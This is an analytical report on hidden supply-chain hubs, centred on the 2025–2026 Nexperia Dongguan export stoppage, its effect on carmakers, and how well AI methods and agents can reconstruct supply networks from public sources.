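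Nobody can replace the famous hubs, ASML, Zeiss and TSMC, within a few years. Chipmakers invested in ASML in 2012, ASML bought a stake in Zeiss in 2016, and governments have subsidised new chip plants in the United States, Japan and Germany, but this has only added capacity. A buyer that discovered today that it depended on ASML would gain very little, whereas one that recognised its dependence on Nittobo in 2023 could have done something about it for half the price of an EUV machine.

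There may be more materials like glass cloth. Hachemi names copper foil, solder mask (the protective coating on a circuit board) and laminates as possible future bottlenecks in the same substrate. *Beyond GPUs* (Chen, 2026) adds capacitors, industrial gases, valves and the ceramic parts of chipmaking machines, whose makers were already gaining bargaining power by June 2026.

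## Nexperia's packaging plant in Dongguan, 2025–2026

Nexperia, a chipmaker headquartered in Nijmegen, the Netherlands, sells some of the simplest parts in electronics, including small logic chips and discrete chips, each usually a single diode or transistor that switches or directs a current. It ships more than 110 billion products a year. Yole Group's *Under the hood* puts its 2024 revenue at $2.06 billion, over half of it from cars. The average product therefore sold for just under two cents, and the cheapest cost a fraction of a cent. In October 2025 a political dispute cut off exports from Nexperia's packaging plant in Dongguan, southern China. Within weeks, carmakers on other continents were cutting production because they lacked these parts.

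### Made in Europe, packaged in China

Nexperia makes most of its wafers in Hamburg and Manchester, then ships them to Asia for packaging and testing. Carmakers can't use the wafers until these steps are done. Hazarika (2025), an analyst at S&P Global Mobility, reports that the chair of Wingtech, Nexperia's Chinese owner, said about 80% of Nexperia's final production capacity was in mainland China, and 70% in Dongguan. Nexperia's other packaging plants are in Malaysia and the Philippines.

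Customers in mainland China provided 48% of Nexperia's revenue. If revenue is a fair guide to volume, customers elsewhere bought 52% of the company's output, while its plants outside China made only 20%. Even if those plants had supplied only foreign customers, they would have filled 38% of those customers' orders (20/52), and the other 62% would have had to come from China.

### How the exports stopped

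Wingtech bought Nexperia between 2018 and 2020. In December 2024 the United States put Wingtech on its Entity List, which restricts what American companies may sell to the firms on it. On 29 September 2025 the United States extended these restrictions to subsidiaries at least half owned by firms on the list, so they also covered Nexperia.

The next day the Dutch economy minister, Vincent Karremans, invoked the Goods Availability Act, a rarely used emergency law. In a letter to parliament (Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs, *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken*, 2025), he accused Nexperia's chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, of moving equipment, money and know-how to a company Zhang controlled outside the group. Karremans argued that without the order, Nexperia's European wafer production would soon have disappeared.

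On 4 October, China's commerce ministry barred Nexperia's Chinese operations and their subcontractors from exporting certain finished products without a licence. Daily Sabah's *How Nexperia crisis disrupted auto supply chains all over again* (2025), a Reuters report based on interviews with a dozen people, describes the ban as retaliation against the Dutch. Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, calls it more likely a response to the new US rule. The three measures came within six days of each other, so their timing doesn't show which of the other two prompted the ban.

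### Is Nexperia's share 5% or 40%?

Hazarika estimates that Nexperia has about 5% of the world market for automotive silicon discretes by revenue, but a much higher share by number of chips. In *The auto industry is panicking about another potential chip shortage*, Felton, Huang and Wilmot (2025) cite an analyst at the research firm TechInsights who said Nexperia had about 40% of a basic category, mainly transistors and diodes. The article doesn't specify whether this is a share of units or of sales, and the category may be narrower than Hazarika's.

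The two figures could still describe the same company. If Nexperia sells a fraction *u* of all the chips in a market, and its rivals' chips cost *r* times as much on average, then

$$
\text{revenue share} = \frac{u}{u + r(1-u)}
$$

If Nexperia sells 40% of the chips (*u*) but earns only 5% of the revenue, its rivals' chips must cost about 13 times as much on average (*r*). For example, if the market consists of 40 Nexperia chips at 1 cent each and 60 rival chips at 12.7 cents each, Nexperia's sales are 40 cents out of about $8. A price gap that large is plausible because the discretes that control an electric car's motor cost far more than a small diode.

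The choice of measure can determine whether an analyst notices Nexperia at all. The Hungarian risk index uses a firm's share of sales to estimate how replaceable it is. If Nexperia's share is 5%, its customers would lose only about 5% of what it used to deliver (5/95), because the index assumes that rivals would supply the rest. If its share is 40%, they would lose 67% (40/60).

Neither share measures how many cars need a Nexperia chip. S&P Global Mobility's *Is the automotive industry facing another chip crisis?* reviewed recent teardowns of about 100 vehicles and found dozens to hundreds of Nexperia chips in every one. This is the most worrying of the three figures because the scarcest part limits output, and it is also the one least likely to show up in a purchasing department's spending records.

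### Which suppliers used Nexperia?

By mid-October Nexperia had told customers it was stopping shipments. It declared force majeure, a contract provision that excuses a company from its obligations in extraordinary circumstances. Carmakers mostly buy these chips inside control units from tier-1 firms such as Bosch, so Nexperia is a tier-2 supplier or further removed. Felton and colleagues report that General Motors surveyed its suppliers on whether they bought chips from Nexperia and how many. GM evidently had no complete record of this, although it had spent 11 weeks counting the parts that the Tohoku earthquake put at risk 14 years earlier.

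According to the Reuters report, Bosch ordered €200 million ($231 million) worth of Nexperia products a year, equal to about 11% of Nexperia's 2024 revenue, but did not have enough alternatives ready. A person at one European carmaker told Reuters that the company didn't normally prepare alternative supplies of such chips because they seemed so cheap and easy to get. Nexperia was therefore a hidden hub mainly because buyers knew its name but had not recognised how much depended on it.

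The shortage forced Nissan to cut production of the Rogue, its top-selling SUV, and Bosch to reduce working hours at some factories. Honda stopped its plant in Celaya, Mexico, which can build about 200,000 cars a year, and cut output elsewhere in North America. The trade site SemiMedia reports that Honda expected to sell about 110,000 fewer vehicles in North America and to lose ¥150 billion in operating profit. That is about $1 billion, or half of Nexperia's yearly revenue.

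Honda's disruption was fairly short. In early November, the company expected its foreign plants to return to normal between 17 and 21 November, according to Adnkronos' *Honda Lowers Full-Year Profit Forecast* (2025). Volkswagen warned in October that it might have to stop production. A person briefed on the matter told Reuters that the German suppliers Bosch, Aumovio, ZF and Hella were days away from halting some production when exports resumed.

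### Why not use another company's diode?

In late October, Hazarika expected substitution to be relatively straightforward. Infineon, Onsemi, Renesas, ROHM and STMicroelectronics all sell equivalent parts that meet the same industry standards. Tier-1 suppliers often had two sources for high-volume parts, and distributors held stock. Diodes also run no software, so Nexperia's customers were in a much easier position than Naka's in 2011, who would have had to rewrite and retune their programs.

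Replacing Nexperia's chips was still difficult. Suppliers often solder them directly onto larger components, such as the power modules that manage electricity, so a supplier has to build the module with the new chip and then test it, which can add months. Parts that look identical on paper can also perform differently in a vehicle, according to Nexperia. Nexperia has a commercial interest in saying this, but Hella, a customer, expected similar difficulty. A person in the industry told Reuters that testing and approving alternatives at Hella could take up to a year, longer than the company had first thought.

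The problem grows with the number of chip types in each control unit. Suppose a unit uses 20 types of Nexperia chip, and the supplier has a 90% chance of already having an approved alternative it can buy for each one. The chance that it has alternatives for all 20 is only about 12% (0.9 to the power of 20). So even if Hazarika is right that most of the chips are easy to replace, a supplier could still be unable to finish most of its control units.

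### Control of the company and control of the plant

The Dutch government's order let the minister block decisions that could harm production or move know-how out of Nexperia, but did not let the ministry run the company. Many news reports said that the government had taken control of Nexperia, a description Karremans rejected. Control over the company's management came from a separate case that some of Nexperia's directors brought before the Enterprise Chamber, a division of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal that deals with company disputes. On 7 October the court suspended Zhang and put all but one of Wingtech's shares under an independent administrator.

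None of this gave the Dutch side control of Dongguan. In Nexperia's *Update on company developments* (2025), published on 14 November, the head office accused its Chinese units of ignoring its instructions, refusing to pay for wafers, telling customers to send money to unauthorised bank accounts and misappropriating the company seals, which Chinese firms use to authorise contracts. This is the head office's account, and Wingtech disputes much of the surrounding story.

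| Who | What they controlled | What they could stop |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch ministry | A veto over major decisions | Moves of equipment and know-how out of Europe |
| Court-appointed officials and head office | European wafer plants, packaging in Malaysia and the Philippines, patents | Wafers for Dongguan |
| Wingtech and local managers | Packaging plants in Dongguan and Wuxi | Packaging of European wafers, payment for them |
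| Chinese commerce ministry | Export licences | Shipments of finished chips from China |

Li Xing, a professor at a Guangdong think tank, told Reuters that the Dutch had "only" taken over "an office building". This exaggerates, because the head office also kept the wafer plants, and a packaging plant cannot work for long without wafers. But cutting off the wafers would also have hurt the European customers the Dutch order was meant to protect. China could block exports of the finished chips while factories inside China kept buying them.

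In a written answer to members of the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament, the minister said the ministry had considered various scenarios beforehand and designed the order so that normal production and exports could continue. The order's terms did allow this, but exports stopped because of a decision by the Chinese government, which the Netherlands could not overrule.

### Exports resumed, but the company stayed divided

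On 1 November, after a meeting between presidents Trump and Xi, the United States and China announced that exports would resume. China began granting exemptions to individual companies. On 19 November the Dutch minister suspended the order, although Nexperia still had to report any transfers of equipment or know-how between its sites.

The court's measures stayed in force, and the company remained split. The head office estimated in November that the Chinese units had enough wafers and finished chips for several months. It offered to sell wafers directly to customers, who could arrange the packaging themselves. Two manufacturers, Melecs and Jabil, got finished chips through their Chinese subsidiaries, which could pay in yuan, as the Dongguan side now required. Lawfare reports that European carmakers found no workaround until January 2026. In February the Enterprise Chamber ordered a full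 investigation and found that the split had severely disrupted the production chain, according to Just Auto's *Dutch court orders Nexperia probe*.

Each side then began replacing the half it had lost. The Chinese units worked with local manufacturers to produce 12-inch wafers, which yield more than twice as many chips as 8-inch ones. Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* reports that early production began in July and August 2026, and that the head of Nexperia China expected its three main product lines to have fully Chinese supply chains by the end of the year. DIGITIMES's *Nexperia China rebuilds 12-inch local supply chain after 330 days* (2026) reports the company's claim that it completed two of these supply chains in August. The 330 days in the title must have started around the end of September 2025, although the head office says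 it kept delivering wafers throughout October.

The Dutch side has been adding capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines and with outside manufacturers. Neither side had finished after a year of urgent work, which suggests that replacing half of a supply chain takes longer than that, even for a simple chip.

### Ownership and the courts in late 2026

Wingtech still owns Nexperia but cannot vote most of its shares. On 11 November 2026 the Enterprise Chamber confirmed that the court-appointed officials could look for a long-term solution, and they are now asking investors about buying a majority or minority stake. According to a Wingtech filing described in Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026), the officials had proposed a permanent split in which Wingtech would keep the Chinese companies and outside investors would take control of the rest. The officials deny that they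 are currently trying to divide the company. Stefan Tilger, the interim chief executive, said in November that the two halves could still reunite, according to TechNode's *Nexperia interim CEO says chipmaker could still reunite with China operations* (2026).

The court also ordered Wingtech to stop obstructing Nexperia's business and to withdraw two claims from a lawsuit in Dongguan, with fines of up to €300 million if it disobeys. Wingtech plans to appeal and argues that the ruling has no legal effect in China. The Dongguan court has frozen 2.14 billion yuan (about $315 million) of assets, including Nexperia's stakes in its Chinese subsidiaries. Evertiq's *Nexperia sues Wingtech for $2 billion in damages* (2026) reports that a court in The Hague has barred Nexperia China from using a Chinese judgment within the EU to limit Nexperia's patent rights. Each court can enforce its rulings mainly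 against property in its own country, so the rulings divide the head office from the plant, as the dispute already had.

Supply has tightened again, this time because of AI demand. Tilger told Reuters in November that Nexperia was "totally oversubscribed", according to Claims Journal's *Chipmakers Warn AI Demand Is Creating Bottlenecks in Automotive Supply Chain* (2026). By this account, some competitors have moved capacity from basic chips to products for AI data centres, and carmakers are suffering "quite heavily". The head of STMicroelectronics gave a similar warning about foundries and packaging companies. Claims Journal's *BMW Supplier Sees 'Mind-Boggling' Chip-Price Rises on AI Demand* (2026) reports that Aumovio expects chip prices to surge in 2027.

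AI demand probably explains only part of why Nexperia's own order books are full. The Dutch side began the dispute with about a fifth of the group's packaging capacity and more than half of its customers by revenue, so it would have been short of capacity even if demand had not grown. Tilger also said that customers wanting chips made without China had brought in extra business. Nexperia's officials are also looking for investors, which gives them some reason to emphasise demand.

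### Had carmakers learned nothing?

Julie Boote, a car-industry analyst in London, told Reuters that carmakers should have had several months' supply of chips, because "that's what they said after the last crisis." Guillaume Cartier, Nissan's chief performance officer, expected this criticism and asked, "do you believe you will change all your supply in three years?"

Cartier has a point about changing suppliers. If approving substitutes for one company's simplest chips can take a year, a carmaker could not approve them for every vulnerable part in three years. Carmakers had also made some changes since 2021. Beardsley (2025), in *European carmakers face Nexperia chip supply shock*, quotes a press release in which the head of the European carmakers' association said carmakers had taken steps to diversify their supply chains but could not reduce the risk to zero.

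But Boote was asking about stock, which doesn't require a new supplier. If a car contains 300 Nexperia chips at two cents each, or $6 worth, three months' stock would cost $5.4 million for a carmaker the size of Honda, which had planned to sell 3.6 million cars that year. Holding that stock would cost about $540,000 a year at 10%, so it would pay for itself if it prevented a $1 billion loss once in 1,850 years. Nobody could have been sure that Nexperia would be the supplier to fail, but stocking ten times as many cheap chips to cover other suppliers would still pay for itself if it prevented such a loss once in 185 years. The real cost would be higher, because dozens of suppliers would have to store and track hundreds of types of chip. Still, Toyota had required its suppliers to keep months of chips in stock since the 2011 earthquake.

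Carmakers seem to have learned from the 2021 chip shortage to worry about microcontrollers and foundries, but not about diodes. A supply map would have shown Dongguan only if it listed plants, because a map of companies and their head offices would have shown Nexperia as a Dutch supplier. The United States had also publicly added Wingtech to its Entity List in December 2024, ten months before the exports stopped. Buyers could not have predicted from this that China would block the exports, but any who had built up stock because of the American restrictions would have had the same chips available in October.

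## How well AI can reconstruct supply networks

When Nexperia stopped shipping chips in October 2025, General Motors had to ask its suppliers whether they used Nexperia's chips. Surveys like this are slow, and many suppliers don't reply. But companies also reveal some of their suppliers and customers on websites, in annual reports and in the trade press, and researchers have tested whether AI can piece together a supply map from this information.

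Alexandra Brintrup's group at the University of Cambridge has worked on reconstructing supply networks since at least 2018. The group began with models that predict missing links from known ones, and now builds AI agents that search the web for evidence of links. Other researchers use language models to extract links that companies have stated in text.

Precision and recall measure the accuracy of the resulting map. Precision is the share of reported links that are real, and recall is the share of real links that the map reports. A map with high precision and low recall is mostly correct but omits many real links.

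### Guessing missing links from known ones

According to *A Knowledge Graph Perspective on Supply Chain Resilience* (2023), Brintrup and colleagues were the first to apply link prediction to a supply network. In link prediction, a model learns from pairs of companies that do or don't trade, then estimates how likely other pairs are to trade. For example, if most known makers of brake controllers buy from a valve maker, a controller maker with no recorded valve supplier probably buys from one too.

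In 2022 Kosasih and Brintrup used a graph neural network to look for links in a car supply network that the buyer didn't know about. This kind of model describes each company with a list of numbers and repeatedly mixes in the lists of its trading partners, so that the numbers reflect the company's place in the network. It then uses the lists around two companies to calculate the probability of a link between them. The model has to learn which kinds of company buy from which, rather than link similar companies as it might link people with similar friends. *Enhancing Supply Chain Visibility with Generative AI* (2024) explains that similar companies often compete instead of trading.

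*Reconstructing supply networks* (2023), a review that Brintrup co-wrote, reports that a graph neural network scored about 0.95 on AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen real link above a randomly chosen pair with no link. Guessing would score 0.5. The review adds that the model's predictions are very difficult to interpret.

A model with an AUROC of 0.95 can still flag far more false links than real ones, because almost all pairs of companies have no link. In the car-industry database behind the simulation by Rolf and colleagues, nearly all the recorded links are among 32,668 companies, and only about one in 5,400 possible supplier–customer pairs among them is linked. A model with that score might find 75% of the real links while wrongly flagging 5% of the other pairs. In this database, it would flag about 148,000 real links and 53 million false ones.

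The model is more helpful when a buyer already has a shortlist. If a resin must come from one of 40 companies, the model would cut the list to about three at the same error rates, with a 75% chance that the right one is still on it. This is probably optimistic, since 40 resin makers are harder for a model to tell apart than 40 companies chosen at random.

Link prediction also has the least data where a hidden hub is most likely. Of the 76,986 companies in the car-industry database, 44,244 have no recorded suppliers or customers. When a small specialist's trading partners are unrecorded, the model cannot learn much from them.

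Some researchers reconstruct only the overall shape of a network. *Synthetic supply networks* (Ng, Mungo and colleagues, 2026) uses public statistics to generate a network of 100,000 artificial companies with 3.8 million links. This network closely matches many features of real ones, such as Hungary's, so economists can use it to study how shocks spread without seeing confidential records. A carmaker cannot use it to find its own suppliers, because the companies in it are not real.

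### Reading links from company websites

In *Reconstructing temporal multi-relational firm networks at scale using large language models* (2026), Köse, Diem and colleagues tried to map the chip industry from what companies had published about themselves. They started with 21,245 semiconductor companies from a commercial directory, 8,538 of which had their own websites. They used a public web archive to collect 170 million pages that these companies had published between 2015 and 2025.

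Most pages on a company's website mention no other company, so the researchers kept only those that linked to another company on their list. They gave about 200,000 pages to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. For each page, the model had to identify whether one company supplied, owned or was a partner of the other, and in which direction. If the text was unclear, it had to report no relationship. The job cost about $130 in model fees and produced a network of just over 1,300 companies, about 6% of the starting list.

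To check the model, people read 100 of the pages. Of the 43 relationships the model reported, 38 were correct (88.4% precision), and it missed 16 of the 54 that people found (70.4% recall). With so few pages, precision could plausibly be anywhere from about 75 to 95%, and recall from about 57 to 81%. The researchers also kept pages without a relationship from dominating the sample, so at least one of the two rates is probably lower across all 200,000 pages.

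The 70% recall covers only the links mentioned in the pages the model was given, not all the links in the industry. Most companies never publish the names of most of their suppliers. The archive also contained no pages from TSMC, the industry's most important foundry, so the researchers had to collect its press releases separately.

### How many links are still missing?

Köse and colleagues compared the supply links they found on the web with those in S&P Capital IQ, a commercial database. Among the 493 companies that appeared in both, the web method found 1,692 links and the database had 3,031, but only 380 were in both. This is 2.3 times the overlap expected by chance, given how many links each company has, so the two sources seem to describe the same industry. But the database lacked 78% of the links from the web, and the web method missed 87% of the links in the database.

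The small overlap suggests that many links are in neither source. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way, called capture–recapture. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and later check what share of a second catch has marks. Köse and colleagues did not publish such an estimate, but their figures allow a rough one. The web method found 380 of the database's 3,031 links, or 12.5%. If it found the same share of all links, the total is

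$$
N \approx \frac{n_1 \times n_2}{m} = \frac{1{,}692 \times 3{,}031}{380} \approx 13{,}500
$$

where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of links in the two sources and *m* is the number in both. Together the sources contain 4,343 different links, about a third of this total.

The formula assumes that the two sources are independent, contain only real links and cover the same period, but none of these assumptions is quite true.

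| Problem | Effect on the estimated total |
|---|---|
| Both sources favour links between prominent companies | Too low |
| Some links never become public | Too low |
| Some reported links are false | Too high |
| The sources cover different years | Too high |
| The same company has different names in the two sources | Too high |

Some of these effects can be checked. Estimating separately the number of links between well-connected companies, between poorly connected ones, and between the two groups removes part of the bias towards prominent companies. The three estimates add up to about 14,900 links, which would put the share found at 29%. If instead 11.6% of the web links are false and all the shared ones are real, the total drops to about 11,900 and the share rises to 35%.

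The difference in dates is harder to correct for. The database goes back to 1996 but the web pages only to 2015, so some links in the database had ended before the web archive began. The total also counts every link that ever existed, including many that are now out of date.

Links that never become public are probably the largest problem, because they appear in neither source. In tax records, which include payments that companies never publicize, the average firm has 30 to 50 suppliers, while the web network has 3.4 supply links per company. The comparison is unfair to the web method because tax records also include electricity bills and other purchases from outside the chip industry, but the gap is so large that the two sources probably show less than a third of all links.

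Missing links also affect risk estimates. *Reconstructing Large Scale Production Networks* (2025) reports that databases listing only major suppliers, as many do, miss most of the spread of damage beyond direct partners. It also finds that neither a company's size nor its number of links is enough to show how much damage its failure would do.

### Finding a hub on a map full of gaps

A map with a third of the links is almost useless for tracing a particular supply chain. If each link has an independent one-in-three chance of being on the map, all four links of a four-link chain appear only 1.2% of the time.

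Finding a hub can be much easier than finding every link, because the map only has to show that several companies buy from the same source. If a hub has 20 direct customers, the chance that at least two of them are on the map is over 99%. If it has three, the chance is 26%. Nittobo is closer to the second case, because only a few laminate makers buy its glass cloth directly. A supplier that keeps all its customers secret could be missing from the map no matter how many it has.

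Gaps also make ordinary suppliers look like single sources. If a company buys a part from three suppliers and each link has a one-in-three chance of being on the map, the map has a 44% chance of showing exactly one. A planner who treated every apparent single source as real would waste a lot of time.

### Larger searches and newer models

One way to fill gaps in supply-chain data is to search more sources. Fukada and Mizuno (2026), in *Snippet-Driven Supply Chain Discovery with LLMs*, searched the web for the suppliers, customers and partners of 130,685 Chinese companies. To save money, they gave a language model only the short summaries that Google shows under each search result. For publicly listed companies, this produced 61,086 links, compared with 6,534 in a standard database based on annual reports, which typically name only a company's five largest suppliers and customers.

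Nobody checked how many of the 61,086 links are real, so the study shows greater coverage but not greater accuracy. When Fukada and Mizuno kept only links from companies' own websites, official disclosures and trusted financial news, 27,790 were left. They also found that the full network was skewed towards companies that attract publicity, such as the carmaker BYD and the phone maker Xiaomi, which get much more of it than a maker of an obscure resin does.

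For a sample of 100 companies, Fukada and Mizuno also had the model read the full web pages. It extracted about 697 relationships per company instead of 35, but processed 251 times as much text. Doing this for all 130,685 companies would take about 640 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models process. At an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, that would cost $640,000, which a large carmaker could easily afford.

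Newer models also seem to make fewer mistakes. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) used gpt-5.6-luna, a 2026 model, to extract relationships between AI companies and their partners from more than 13,000 documents. They tried to check 50 of these relationships against the sources. Forty-five were correct in every detail, one described an existing relationship as only proposed, and four could not be checked because of problems such as deleted pages. The model was therefore correct in 45 of the 46 cases that could be checked, compared with 38 of 43 for GPT-4o-mini. The tasks differed, however, and part of the improvement may be due to the sources, since news articles usually state relationships more clearly than company websites do.

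Cen and colleagues did not measure recall. Their searches start from 36 large developers of AI models, and coverage is densest around those companies. They point out that private deals don't appear in public documents and that press releases can contain exaggerations.

Language models can sometimes infer company names that a report leaves out. American companies are now allowed to report a customer that brings in more than 10% of their revenue without naming it. Yang and Zhang (2026), in *LLM Latent Edge Measurement*, had agents running on Anthropic's Claude read the annual reports of 42 large companies and infer such names from context. For example, "our largest customer" in a memory maker's report might be Nvidia. Of the 547 relationships the agents recorded, 43% involved a named company, 27% involved an inferred one, and 28% gave only a category, such as "uranium suppliers", that was too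 broad to link to a specific company.

Yang and Zhang then combined these records with the model's background knowledge into 149 links, and a separate AI agent tried to disprove 30 of them. It confirmed 23, judged four plausible and refuted three. The three refuted links were among those the system had rated weakest, so its ratings were useful. But this test was much easier than finding the source of a ten-cent part, because the 42 companies are famous and the links include competitors as well as suppliers.

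### Sending agents to look

Brintrup's group now builds agents that identify gaps in the information they have collected and search for what is missing, which a language model limited to a fixed set of pages cannot do. *Helicase* (Long, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns a question into a series of searches, records the answers as a network of companies and products, and searches again where those answers are least certain.

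Helicase runs several searches for the same fact and scores how much the results disagree, from 0 for full agreement to 1 for complete uncertainty. It multiplies the scores as new evidence arrives. Two searches that each score 0.4 give a combined uncertainty of 0.16, and a third with the same score lowers it to 0.064. Multiplying is reasonable if the sources are independent, but if three websites have copied the same press release, the uncertainty should still be 0.4. Long and colleagues acknowledge this problem and warn that someone could also fool the system by planting the same false claim on several websites.

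The test of Helicase used 80 questions about consumer goods, food, electronics and cars. Some questions needed one fact, and others needed several facts combined. The facts were either well documented or hard to find. For questions about one fact, the table gives the share of correct answers. For the rest, it gives the F1 score, a kind of average of precision and recall that is low if either is low.

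| System | One well-documented fact | Several well-documented facts | One obscure fact | Several obscure facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helicase | 0.95 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, without web search | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.63 |
| Simple search agent using Qwen3-235B | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.32 |

In one example, the system traced lithium from Australian mines through refiners and battery makers to Tesla's factories and products, producing a network of 28 points and 45 links. Each question cost 20 to 45 cents.

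The test has only 20 questions of each kind, and another AI model scored the answers, although it agreed with experts in more than 90% of the cases they checked. Helicase answered every question about an obscure fact correctly but gave suitable sources for only 65% of them, which is a problem for a buyer who has to act on the answer. On the hardest questions, its average confidence differed from its accuracy by 25 percentage points.

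More importantly, people had already found the answers to all 80 questions in public sources. The test therefore measures how well the system finds public information, not how much of a real supply chain is public.

It also provides little evidence about the best current models. Helicase ran on Qwen3-Next-80B, a fairly small open model, and Claude could not search the web. Claude still scored twice as high as the simple search agent on the hardest questions, which suggests that the underlying model matters a great deal. Helicase might do considerably better with a stronger model, but none of these studies tested that.

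Agents can also fail badly. In *Coverage-Aware Web Crawling*, Qi, Qi and Wagh (2026) built a search system with GPT-4o-mini that chose which pages to read next by looking for gaps in its own map. After 144 pages, it had found 19 of 195 known makers of chip manufacturing equipment. Only two of the 542 relationships it extracted were supply links between companies. Link prediction suggested 60 more supply links, but later searches found none of them. The experiment was tiny and cost four cents in model fees, so it is better evidence that companies rarely name their customers than of what agents can do.

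### Has AI found a hub before it failed?

None of these studies reports a case in which AI identified a hidden hub that later failed. Helicase's example, the few suppliers of an ingredient in Procter & Gamble's hair products, only illustrates a possible weak point. Companies may have found real hubs with AI and not disclosed them, since a buyer building up stock has no reason to alert its competitors.

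AI could probably have found Nittobo early, because the laminate makers' investor briefings were public but easy to miss. Naka would have been much harder to find before the 2011 earthquake, because the evidence was scattered across its customers' private files.

Researchers could test whether an AI agent can find hidden hubs by giving it only documents from before a known supplier failure and asking it to list the suppliers whose failure would do the most damage. They would also have to count false alarms, because a list of 10,000 suppliers would probably include the right one. The model's training data would have to end before the failure, or its answer might draw on later reports of what happened.

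### What a link leaves out

Even a complete list of suppliers and customers would not be enough to find every hub. A link between two companies doesn't show which part one buys from the other, which plant makes it, how much stock there is, or whether anyone else could supply it.

Knowing which part a supplier provides matters because large suppliers sell many different things. Rolf and colleagues cite Robert Bosch Korea, which has 101 products in the car-industry database but supplies Beijing Hyundai with only two of them, both engine electronics. A planner who knew only that the two companies were linked might count a maker of door modules as a possible replacement. A typical lost product had about 31,000 possible suppliers when Rolf and colleagues counted any company that shared a product with the failed supplier, but about 830 when they required a similar product.

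In one simulation, a ranking based only on the shape of the supply network identified 20 of the 50 suppliers whose failure did the most damage. Adding how easily customers could replace each product raised this to 32, but the ranking still missed 18. Most of the products in the simulation were guesses, so the exact numbers are uncertain.

Individual plants are even harder to map than companies. Köse and colleagues combined all the companies that share a website to avoid counting the same company several times, which would distort the network. This turned Sony's separate chip businesses into a single point on the map. The same step would hide the fact that most of Nexperia's chips passed through Dongguan. Splitting one company into several also hides hubs. Fukada and Mizuno found that different spellings and translations could cause this, and a shared supplier listed under three names looks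 like three independent suppliers.

Public sources can suggest substitute suppliers. Rolf and colleagues looked at 3,282 cases in which a carmaker bought the same product for the same model from two suppliers. Their method compares product names, and it listed the second supplier as a possible replacement for the first in 86% of these cases. But product names don't show whether a part has the right specifications or has passed a particular buyer's qualification, and these determine how long a stoppage lasts.

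### What better AI can and cannot fix

Some of these gaps exist because nobody has read or connected the available evidence, and better AI should close many of them. Others exist because the companies involved have never shared the information.

| Missing from the map | What better AI could do with public sources | What it would still need from companies |
|---|---|---|
| Links on pages nobody has checked | Read more pages, file types and languages | Nothing |
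| One company under several names | Match the names | Usually nothing |
| Customers that a report doesn't name | Infer the most likely one | Confirmation |
| The part behind a link | Search catalogues, announcements and product teardowns | Parts lists |
| The plant that makes it | Narrow down the possible sites | The production site for each part |
| Stock | Estimate the total from published accounts | The amount of each part |
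| Approved alternatives | List companies with similar products | Qualification records |

A better model will not always read a page more accurately. Köse and colleagues attribute most of GPT-4o-mini's remaining errors to text so ambiguous that people also disagreed about it. An agent could look for another document, but if the companies have published nothing else, it can only guess.

A carmaker already has some of the private information, such as its own parts lists, stocks and approved suppliers. It could combine these with a public map of the supply network and use AI to decide which suppliers to question first. It still depends on other companies for information about the lower tiers. Toyota's RESCUE database contains plant addresses because suppliers agreed to provide them, and web searches could not have produced the same list.

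Companies might be more willing to share warnings than supplier lists. *Detecting Early Warning Signals by Tracing Supply Chain Disruptions* (2026) simulates a system in which each company monitors its own inventory and passes limited messages along the supply chain, so that the companies can locate a disruption without any of them seeing the whole network. The simulation gives each company only one active supplier for each input, which is much simpler than a real supply chain. Such a system would detect a disruption only after it had begun to affect inventories, so it could help companies respond sooner but would not identify vulnerable plants beforehand.

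## Would an AI with a better supply map hold an advantage over human planners?

No published study shows an AI identifying a hidden hub before it failed. But models are improving quickly and each search costs little, so somebody may soon manage it. The argument that this would give the AI or its owner an advantage over human planners has five steps:

1. Some plants are critical to many products.
2. Most buyers who depend on these plants do not realise it.
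3. An AI can find the plants.
4. The AI or its owner can act on the discovery before others do.
5. The gain lasts long enough to matter.

Critical plants exist, as competing carmakers learned from the disruptions at Naka in 2011 and Dongguan in 2025. It is less clear that buyers overlook them, since the direct customers of Nexperia and Nittobo already knew both companies. An AI would therefore often find hubs that somebody already knew about. This could still be valuable in a shortage, because a buyer only has to know sooner than the other buyers.

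AI can probably find only some hubs, because public sources seem to show less than a third of the supply links between chip companies and rarely show which plant makes a part. Human planners can also use AI, so the main advantage is likely to go to organisations that use it well. For example, Long and colleagues have published the code for Helicase, so a carmaker could run it alongside its own parts lists and stock records, which an outsider with a better model would not have.

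The last two steps depend on what the owner does with the map. The owner could protect itself against a stoppage, buy scarce parts before its rivals, or use a hub to pressure others.

### Avoiding losses

A buyer that only wants to protect itself doesn't need to be first or to keep its map secret. In the earlier Ford example, a fire at the chip plant that supplied both sensor makers cost $120 million, while holding six more weeks' stock of a $1 sensor cost $6,000 a year. Ford would benefit just as much from that stock if General Motors built up its own, provided the sensor makers had spare capacity when the orders arrived.

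AI should be good at this work because there is so much of it and most of it is dull. Helicase cost at most 45 cents a question, so asking ten questions about each of 30,000 components would cost up to $135,000. Checking the answers would cost more. If the search wrongly flagged 5% of the components, staff would have 1,500 false alarms to investigate.

Getting a company to act on a supply risk is harder than identifying the risk. Carmakers knew after 2021 that chips could run out, yet many had too few diodes in 2025. Toyota's temporary lead in 2021 also seems to have come more from its stock of chips than from its supplier database. A better list of risks is little help unless the company will also pay for extra stock.

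### Buying ahead of a shortage

Suppose ten buyers each want 10 units of a part, but the only plant that makes it can supply 80. If the plant divides its output equally, each buyer gets 8. If some buyers learn of the shortage early and place their full orders first, the rest share whatever is left.

| Buyers who know early | Units for each early buyer | Units for each other buyer |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 8 |
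| 1 | 10 | 7.8 |
| 5 | 10 | 6 |
| 8 | 10 | 0 |
| All 10 | 8 | – |

The plant makes 80 units in every case. A single early buyer gains 2 units, and the other nine lose so little that they may not notice. With five early buyers, the other five lose 2 units each. Once all ten know, none can buy ahead of the others, so each gets 8 units again.

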